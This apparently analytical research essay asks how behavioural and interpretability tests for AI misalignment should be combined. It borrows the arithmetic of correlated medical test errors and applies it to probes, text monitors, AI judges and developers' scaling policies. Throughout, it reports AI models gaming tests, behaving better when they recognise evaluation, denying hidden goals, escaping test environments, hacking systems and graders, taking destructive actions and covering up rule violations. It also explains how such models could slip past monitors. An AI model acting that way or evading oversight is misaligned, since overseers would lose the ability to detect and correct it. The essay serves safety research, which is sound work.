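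Interpretability tools helped investigators with some models and hindered them with others. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by almost 4 percentage points for models with stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often failed to use good evidence, or followed a misleading result instead of asking useful questions.

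These success rates are a form of sensitivity, and the benchmark has no false positive rate because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. False positives do occur, since models whose activations were altered to make them more honest often reported misalignment that they did not have.

### Both kinds of test on the same cases

To measure shared errors, researchers would have to run a behavioural test and an interpretability test on the same cases and publish all eight counts, as was done for the ultrasound markers. No study of misalignment tests appears to have published these counts. Several have run both kinds of test on the same cases, but they report each test's accuracy separately or the accuracy of a combined score.

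Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with AI monitors that read only the visible transcript. They gave an AI agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, also instructed it to pursue a hidden second task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of scenarios and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitor. The gap was wider at a strict threshold with a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on one large model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did.

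Part of that advantage may come from the probes reading the activations of a model that had already processed its instructions. The text monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, or to its reasoning.

As with the ultrasound markers, the separate error rates of the probe and the text monitor do not determine how often both err on the same step. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, the share that both wrongly flag could be anywhere from 0% to 1%.

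*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compared monitors that use the visible text, the activations, or both. The monitors had to predict whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, or whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in its data. The comparison shows how much activations can add, although none of these is misalignment. Gao set each threshold on separate data to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%. The table gives the sensitivity of each monitor.

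| What the monitor predicts | False alarm limit | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 5% | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| High-stakes request | 10% | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Refusal | 5% | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Refusal | 10% | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Obeying a planted instruction | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Obeying a planted instruction | 10% | 58% | 53% | 58% |

Activations helped most in predicting high-stakes requests at the 5% limit, so the two sources must have missed some different requests. But the text monitor used only word patterns, and a better one might have closed the gap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes for high-stakes requests performed about as well as medium-sized language models reading the text, while using much less computing power.

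For planted instructions, activations added nothing. At the 10% false-alarm limit, the combined monitor and the text monitor made the same decision on all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. Both also exceeded the limit, with false alarms on 20% of cases. Of the 75 cases with at least one safe run, the text monitor gave a false alarm on 15 and the activation monitor on 14. If those errors were independent, about 3 cases would have had both, but the totals are consistent with any number from 0 to 14. Requiring both monitors to agree could therefore remove every false alarm or only one of the text monitor's 15.

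False alarm rates also depend on whether they are measured per step or per task. Gao points out that if a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, a harmless task with ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one. A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. One of Gao's had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual runs with planted instructions, but at the 5% false alarm limit it detected none of the 38 cases.

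Gao argues that, in principle, activations contain no information missing from the text, because a given model calculates them from the text it has read. An observer with the full text, a copy of the model and enough computing power could calculate them too. A probe's advantage over a text monitor must therefore come from making the information easier to use, or from text that the monitor did not see.

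That argument applies to one known model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Without the chain of thought, the transcripts have the same structure, so a text monitor cannot tell them apart. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is the best evidence so far that interpretability can catch cases that reading the text would miss. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an earlier, less encouraging comparison across seven kinds of lie, in which every detector, including those that used activations, failed most often where the transcript alone could not reveal the lie.

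AuditBench includes one planted behaviour that interpretability tools revealed more often than chat alone, and another that both usually missed. The first was scepticism about AI regulation. On one model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The second was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and none of the interpretability tools helped. A different behavioural tool, which made the model write the user's messages, revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

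### How developers use both kinds of evidence

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document that presents safety results for the model, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The behavioural and interpretability evidence agree, but the interpretability finding concerns actions already known to be bad, just as US blood centres ran Western blots only on donations that had already tested positive. The agreement adds less if the same analyses would often indicate awareness of wrongdoing during harmless actions too.

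Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card covers an automated behavioural audit and interpretability work in separate sections, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but the evidence is less separate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), quotes a passage saying that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from the behavioural audit, and an AI judge then scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects a state, such as awareness of being tested, to a specific choice the model made.

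OpenAI describes two behavioural safeguards for GPT-6 Astra: an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says in the card that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly, according to the news outlet Transformer.

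### Labels that come from the text

Probes can inherit errors from behavioural evidence because their training labels usually come from someone reading the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, and they used AI judges to help filter the labels. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they measured this against another AI model's verdicts. If AI judges tend to mistake a certain kind of harmless statement for a lie, a probe can learn the same mistake.

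When the researchers tested the probes, an AI judge also decided which of the agent's steps counted as harmful. If that judge and a text monitor both misread a harmless step as sabotage, the monitor's false positive counts as a correct detection. Medical researchers face the same problem when they score a new test against an imperfect established one.

In the hidden-goal tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and the honest denials that it had not. This made the labels cleaner but removed every lie the monitor missed, some of which the probe might also have missed. HIV panels that exclude any specimen that was positive on an initial test can hide shared errors in a similar way.

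*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the general problem with taking labels from the chain of thought, which is that any deception the model does not write down is labelled as honest. A detector that responds only to written signs of deception would then look perfect, and a better detector that also found unwritten deception would appear to produce false positives.

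### Model organisms used for both tests

Researchers develop both interpretability and behavioural tests on the same model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned. These may be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its activations and can make the behaviour unusually distinct. Both kinds of test may therefore perform well on model organisms but miss the same real cases.

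Some model organisms may not be lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found limited evidence that most hold the beliefs they are supposed to conceal. A model might have learned to deny something as a reflex, or might have come to believe its denial. If a probe and a text judge both classify such a denial as honest, each result would count as a miss, although both might be correct.

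The training method is another hidden factor that can make tests' errors correlate, as hidden factors do in medical testing. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the models easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. This difference alone would create little dependence. If two tools had those success rates and erred independently within each group, both would fail on the same 42% of models in an even mixture of the two groups, compared with 40% if their errors were fully independent. A stronger factor, such as a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, would make the errors much more dependent.

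### Judges that make the same mistakes

When one AI model judges both the behavioural and the interpretability evidence, its misunderstandings can affect both results. Using a different model to judge each does not fully solve this, because different language models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family.

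*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave 1,000 items to a panel of nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ].

For this panel, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

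Choosing AI judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 when they chose the better of two answers, close to the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Six leading judges provided as much evidence as about 1.9 independent votes. Adding five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8, because errors were less correlated between the two groups than within each group.

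Different types of judge can also fail on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include similar training data, overly literal reading of the instructions and a tendency to avoid giving top marks, but the data were not enough to tell which were responsible.

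None of these studies had judges look for misalignment, so the correlation could be higher or lower in that task. If two judges each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases and their errors on those cases had a correlation of 0.42, they would both flag the same 2.2% of them, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass both behavioural and interpretability tests. It does nothing wrong for a judge to see, and its activations at that moment may contain no lie or harmful plan for a probe to detect.

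In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task on which models often cheat and added one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The cheating rate of the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

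Interpretability can at least show when a model treats a situation as a test, even if the model does not mention it. According to figures that cheema quotes, internal evidence indicated that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so it is unclear how far to discount the audit's results.

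Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a wrong explanation made them worse. A behavioural test can therefore give a false positive when a model misunderstands it.

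In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' model organisms, whether a probe detected a problem depended on the circumstances. When its instructions describe the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company and denies doing so. When they describe the user as a free customer, it behaves normally. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free customers, no more than expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal of promoting the company when it is serving free customers.

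Suppose auditors use each role half the time, and a behavioural test detects the steering in 90% of conversations with business customers and in none with free customers. The probe then has an overall sensitivity of 48% and the behavioural test 45%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the steering in 29% of conversations. Because both results depend on the role, they both miss it in 49%. Their errors could also be correlated if the model recognised a test and this switched off both the harmful behaviour and its internal signs.

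### The lack of confirmed cases

All these accuracy figures come from models that researchers instructed or trained to misbehave. The most important cases are those where a capable model deceives people to pursue its own aim, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of these that they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To establish that a model did this, researchers have to know what it believes and intends, as well as what it said.

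Role-play makes deception difficult to identify. In one widely used test, the model is told that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach, and a user playing the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

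Training a model organism does not remove the uncertainty because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore confirm only the lies that existing methods can detect, and the tests remain unproven on other lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

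Real incidents are becoming another source of cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite agents that escaped from their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. In September 2026, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Such incidents confirm that a model did something harmful, but not why. They are also discovered mainly through behaviour, so a collection of them would leave out the cases that behavioural monitoring missed, including, as in the cancer screening trial, any that both kinds of test missed.

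Shared false positives are no easier to count, because researchers would need models known not to be misaligned. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 such models, none flagged by both tests, to show that both tests wrongly flag the same model no more than 1% of the time. AuditBench's main collection has 56 models, all derived from the same original and all with a planted behaviour.

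## Requiring the two kinds of AI evidence to agree

AI developers sometimes make if-then commitments, which are promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign policy think tank, gives their basic form: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing the model if necessary.

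The trigger in that form is a capability, which testers can often demonstrate directly. Misalignment is harder to use as a trigger because any test for it can be wrong. One answer is an agreement requirement, which applies the AND rule so that the commitment takes effect only when behavioural and interpretability evidence both indicate misalignment. The developer then acts on a false alarm only if both tests give one, but fails to act on a misaligned model if either test misses it.

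A developer that promises to release a model only when both kinds of test find nothing wrong is using the OR rule, because one bad result is enough to stop the release. This promise is easy to confuse with the opposite rule, since it also sounds like a demand for agreement.

### What Anthropic's policy asks for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, does not require the two kinds of evidence to agree. Its misalignment threshold depends on what a model can do and how people use it. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong argument that the system will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

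As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects this argument to draw on "some combination" of four things:

- restrictions and code review that limit a model's opportunities for sabotage
- assessments showing that it lacks the ability to commit irreversible sabotage, which would usually have to go unnoticed
- monitoring or restriction of its behaviour inside the company
- evidence that it has no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users

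A developer that waits for two positive tests can carry on by default, whereas Anthropic recommends that the developer justify carrying on. But the policy has no rule for combining the evidence, so strong monitoring might make up for a worrying interpretability result. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

The policy mentions interpretability only for AI that can automate research. At that level, Anthropic plans alignment assessments that use interpretability, along with adversarial exercises to test its auditing methods. It also recommends very high standards of evidence, because AI systems might by then do much of the analysis and be able to manipulate it.

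An earlier version of the policy was closer to an if-then commitment on misalignment. According to Anthropic's record of changes, once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the company had to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had mitigated them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that this judgement was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

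Version 3.0, released later that month, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility.

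The one remaining promise to delay is in an appendix. It applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Both conditions must hold, but they concern capability and competition rather than two kinds of evidence about the same model.

Other developers can act on one kind of evidence alone. OpenAI's alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is behavioural and can by itself block a model from internal use.

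Even capability triggers lead to disagreement. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

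### Reasons to wait for agreement

The main argument for waiting is that harmful behaviour can have more than one explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a fault in the test environment gave them internet access. According to Calvin, whose account Mowshowitz reproduces, the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty setup rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Evidence from inside a model could help choose between such explanations.

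False alarms may also do harm. If Anthropic is right about competition, stopping work on a harmless model could increase the total risk by giving less careful developers the lead. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He does not specify what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

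These are reasons to want good evidence before taking drastic action, but they do not show that the evidence must include a positive result of each kind. If the behavioural evidence is ambiguous, a developer can also repeat the test without the fault, as a clinic repeats an HIV test on a fresh sample.

### Reasons to act on one signal

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues for a behavioural trigger. It suggests that someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 would have promised to pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. It concludes that developers should pause now, because models have since done or nearly done these things. Using a 2020 standard guards against people weakening the standard as they approach it, although that standard could also have been a poor one.

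Developers have already responded to behavioural evidence without stating that internal evidence must confirm it. One of the two reasons that *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives for slowing AI progress is an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei feared that equally misaligned but more capable agents could cause catastrophic damage. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the recent incidents.

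Requiring behavioural evidence also fits badly with how Anthropic now defines misalignment. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 risk report defines misalignment as a hidden property of a particular computation in a particular context. The computation counts as misaligned if a fully informed, reasonable person would find it clearly objectionable and it could plausibly influence the model's output, even if nobody can observe it. A developer that required the two kinds of evidence to agree would therefore ignore some cases that meet this definition until they produced visible bad behaviour.

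Mowshowitz also objects to the report's claim that test awareness only partly undermines alignment assessments. A dangerously misaligned model has more reason to behave well when it recognises a test, so the assessments may be least reliable for the most dangerous models. The AND rule cannot fix this, because it never finds more misaligned models than the behavioural test alone.

Finally, when a trigger has two conditions, a developer has two results it could try to explain away. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or otherwise get around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. This would hurt the AND rule more than the OR rule, as the following example shows.

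### An invented example

Suppose we run both kinds of test on 1,000 AI models, 100 of which are misaligned. The behavioural test detects 70% of the misaligned models and the interpretability test detects 60%. Each test wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. These numbers are invented, and measured accuracy varies widely with the model and the tool.

| | Errors independent | Correlation of 0.5 in both groups |
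|---|---|---|
| AND rule, misaligned models found | 42 | 53 |
| AND rule, false alarms | 9 | 50 |
| AND rule, PPV | 82% | 52% |
| OR rule, misaligned models found | 88 | 77 |
| OR rule, false alarms | 171 | 131 |
| OR rule, PPV | 34% | 37% |

If the errors are independent, the AND rule finds 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the harmless ones. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises sensitivity by 11 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.5 points. There are nine harmless models for every misaligned one, so the correlation adds about 40 false alarms for every 11 extra detections.

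The behavioural test alone has a PPV of 44%. Requiring interpretability evidence to agree raises this to 82% if the errors are independent, but only to 52% if they have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the developer misses another 17 misaligned models, and nearly half of the models flagged by both tests are false positives.

Now suppose the developer explains away one in five correct positive results from each test, and that these mistakes and the tests' errors are independent. The AND rule then finds 27 misaligned models instead of 42, a loss of over a third, and the OR rule finds 77 instead of 88, a loss of an eighth.

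All the PPVs depend on the assumption that 10% of the models are misaligned. Two positive results multiply the odds of misalignment by 42 if the errors are independent and by about 10 if they have a correlation of 0.5.

| Share of models misaligned | PPV of AND if errors are independent | PPV of AND with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 52% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% |

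A developer who thinks misalignment is rare could accept that both tests came back positive and still conclude that the model is probably fine, while someone who thinks it is common would treat the same results as nearly conclusive. HIV programmes can measure how many of their clients have HIV, but nobody knows how many AI models are misaligned. A rule that requires agreement therefore needs to state in advance that agreement is enough. Otherwise, the developer can dispute the base rate after seeing the results.

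### When the best-behaved models give themselves away

So far the dependence has been positive, with both tests tending to detect the same models. An AI model could realistically hide misalignment from one test and, by hiding it, reveal it to another. Medicine rarely has to consider a patient who does this with an illness.

Of the 100 misaligned models in the example, 70 misbehave in the behavioural test and 30 behave well. Suppose those 30 behave well because they recognise the test and conceal their aims, and the interpretability test detects the concealment every time. The interpretability test finds 60 misaligned models in total, so the other 30 must be among the 70 that misbehave. The AND rule then finds only 30% of misaligned models, while the OR rule finds all of them.

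The AND rule does badly because the behavioural test clears the models that the interpretability test is best at finding. Neither test has become less accurate. If false alarms are still independent, the AND rule's PPV is 77%, so a developer who looked only at how often its alarms were correct would see little sign of the 70 models it missed.

The correlation between real errors would probably be less extreme, and its direction depends on what a model does internally when it recognises a test. Suppose half of the misaligned models recognise the behavioural test, which detects 50% of those models and 90% of the rest. The interpretability test could detect either a larger or a smaller share of the models that recognise the behavioural test than of the rest.

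| | Internal signs stronger in models that recognise the test | Internal signs weaker in those models |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability sensitivity, models that recognise the test | 80% | 40% |
| Interpretability sensitivity, other misaligned models | 40% | 80% |
| Sensitivity of the AND rule | 38% | 46% |
| Sensitivity of the OR rule | 92% | 84% |

In both columns, overall sensitivity is 70% for the behavioural test and 60% for the interpretability test, so a developer who measured each test separately could not tell which column applied.

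There is some evidence for each. The model organism that hid its promotion of a fictional company only from business customers fits the second column, because the probe found nothing when the model behaved normally for other customers. The first column would fit a model that shows internal signs of concealment while its written output looks innocent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, describes something similar. Internal features linked to avoiding suspicion were active even when the model's written reasoning left it unclear whether the model knew what it was doing. That analysis concerned actions already known to be bad, so it does not show how often such features would reveal a model that behaved well.

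The same summary describes another way the two kinds of evidence can disagree. Activity associated with calm and relaxation led the model to deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while activity associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A monitor that treated paranoia as a warning sign might therefore raise more alarms in the runs where the model behaved better.

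Negative behavioural evidence combined with positive interpretability evidence therefore deserves particular attention. In HIV testing, a negative antibody test and a positive RNA test can mean a very recent infection, and clinicians do not wait for antibodies to appear before acting. For AI, requiring agreement means treating good behaviour combined with internal signs of concealment as a negative result, although it could be either a false alarm from the probe or the most dangerous kind of true positive.

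### Writing a better rule

The medical evidence suggests several ways to improve a rule for acting on misalignment. Developers could start by publishing all eight counts for every pair of tests. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on companies' opaque judgements, and that there are still no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Outsiders could use the eight counts to calculate the accuracy of any rule a developer proposed, though the counts would not fully solve these problems.

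The counts for harmless models matter most for an agreement requirement. Finding no shared false alarms among even 300 harmless models would show only that the joint false positive rate is below about 1%, the rate that independence predicts in the example. A smaller study could still detect a serious problem. If the correlation were 0.5, the joint rate would be 5.5%, and a study of 56 harmless models would have only a 4% chance of finding no shared false alarms.

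Tests should also have different causes of error. For example, a probe trained on labels from a text judge is a poor check on that judge. The same is true of the assumptions behind a safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim because many of the others treat the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. If a model could hide its misalignment, several lines of evidence would fail together.

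Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment assessments and internal monitoring would each miss a severely misaligned model 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, both would miss it 0.25% of the time. But if four-fifths of each method's misses came from covert capabilities that defeat both, they would both miss it about 4% of the time, or 16 times as often. Anthropic includes the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes in its list of the report's limitations, but the list does not quantify this risk.

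Outside reviewers can make errors less dependent on each other if they see new evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Similarly, a second doctor who reads the same laboratory printout can catch faulty reasoning but not a swapped specimen. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Amodei has since committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they could look for evidence that the company had missed or misunderstood.

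A developer should also decide in advance what counts as agreement. In a UK government test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single run would miss the behaviour about four times in five, and ten runs would miss it about one time in ten. The number of runs therefore affects whether the behavioural evidence is positive.

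The definition of agreement also affects false alarms. Suppose two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of a harmless model's runs, independently, and the developer examines 100 runs. If agreement means that both monitors flag the same run, the chance of a false agreement is about 1%. If it means only that each monitor flags at least one of the 100 runs, the chance is about 40%. A commitment that requires "both kinds of evidence" without defining agreement could be very strict or very lenient.

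Developers also need a plan for results that disagree. They could treat these results as inconclusive, as WHO does in its HIV testing strategy, and list the likely explanations with a follow-up test for each.

| Behavioural test | Interpretability test | Possible explanations | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Harmful behaviour without concealment, role-play, a faulty test, or a probe trained on a different kind of deception | Repeat the scenario without the fault, and try a different interpretability tool |
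| Negative | Positive | A model that recognised the test, behaviour that appears only in other circumstances, or a probe that reacts to the subject of deception | Test the model in conditions closer to real use, and try the probe on harmless text about deception |

The follow-up should not be another AI judge reading the same transcript, because that judge may repeat an error that one of the first two tests already made, just as a third antibody test used as a tiebreaker may.

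Finally, the developer has to weigh missed cases against false alarms. In the example, using the threshold from the first section and assuming independent errors, the AND rule is best only if missing a misaligned model is less than about 3 times as bad as a false alarm. The OR rule is best if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad, and between those values the developer should follow the behavioural test alone. If the misaligned models that behave well are the ones whose internals reveal the misalignment, the OR rule is best once a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

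Missing a misaligned model could be catastrophic, which favours the OR rule, but that rule would also flag 171 of the 900 harmless models, and no developer is likely to halt work that often. The developer should instead match its response to the evidence, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Suppose missing a misaligned model is twice as bad as needlessly halting work on a harmless one, and 20 times as bad as needlessly investigating one. Halting is then justified when the chance of misalignment is above 33%, and investigating when it is above about 5%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the chance of misalignment is 82% after two positives, 26% after a behavioural positive alone, 18% after an interpretability positive alone and 2% after two negatives. The developer should therefore halt after two positives and investigate after one. The same plan is best if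 the correlation between errors is 0.5.

It is therefore reasonable to require both kinds of evidence to agree before taking the most disruptive response, provided that one positive result is enough for less disruptive precautions such as further testing, closer monitoring and restricted access. This assumes that the developer can find out by investigating whether the model is misaligned. If not, the developer has only postponed the choice between halting and carrying on.

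### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The arithmetic applies to any two tests, but AI developers, unlike medical researchers, mostly cannot measure the numbers it requires. HIV researchers could examine millions of blood donations from separate people. There are far fewer AI models, and many are related to each other. Four developers took part in METR's pilot assessment of AI agents used inside AI companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

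Related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose researchers make 300 harmless models by modifying 10 original models in 30 ways each, and that shared false alarms have a correlation of 0.2 between models with the same origin. The formula used earlier for panels of AI judges shows that these 300 models provide as much information as about 44 independent ones. If none of them produced a shared false alarm, the upper limit on the joint false positive rate would be roughly 7%, compared with 1% for 300 independent models.

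Medical researchers can also usually agree on who has a disease. Under Anthropic's definition, the ideal judge of misalignment is a person who fully understands a computation, perhaps through interpretability tools that do not yet exist. If future researchers used better interpretability tools as the reference standard, today's interpretability tests might look more accurate than they are, because the tests would share some of the standard's errors. Behavioural tests have the same advantage now, because researchers take their labels from text.

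Misalignment also varies in kind and severity. Anthropic's report distinguishes misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations from misalignment that depends on context, and known forms from unknown ones. The company has already observed misalignment in its models but considers the expected catastrophic harm from the known forms low. The behavioural and interpretability evidence even agreed when early versions of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, covered up rule violations. A commitment triggered whenever both kinds of evidence show any misalignment would arguably have taken effect already, so the trigger must also specify how severe the misalignment has to be.

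The tests also change from model to model. A laboratory can use the same HIV test on the next patient, but researchers usually have to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe works on a particular model's activations. The old probe's error rates are only a rough guide to the new one's. Anthropic bases part of its case for current models on experience with earlier ones, but it lists the possibility of sudden changes at larger scale as a limitation.

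Behavioural evidence also depends on where a developer looks. Anthropic found its first three cybersecurity incidents by using an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which a model had internet access, and a later scan of these found a fourth incident, which was by then seven months old. If the first search had found nothing, it would have been a negative result from a test of unknown sensitivity.

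The most fundamental difference from medical testing is that an AI model and the process that trains it can both respond to the tests. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has just taught models to game alignment benchmarks, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes a section on the risk of contaminating its tests in this way. Under the AND rule, a model that learns to evade either test escapes detection. Suppose training reduced the interpretability test's sensitivity in the example from 60% to 10% without making any model safer. With independent errors, the AND rule would then find 7% of misaligned models instead of 42%, and the OR rule would find 73% instead of 88%.
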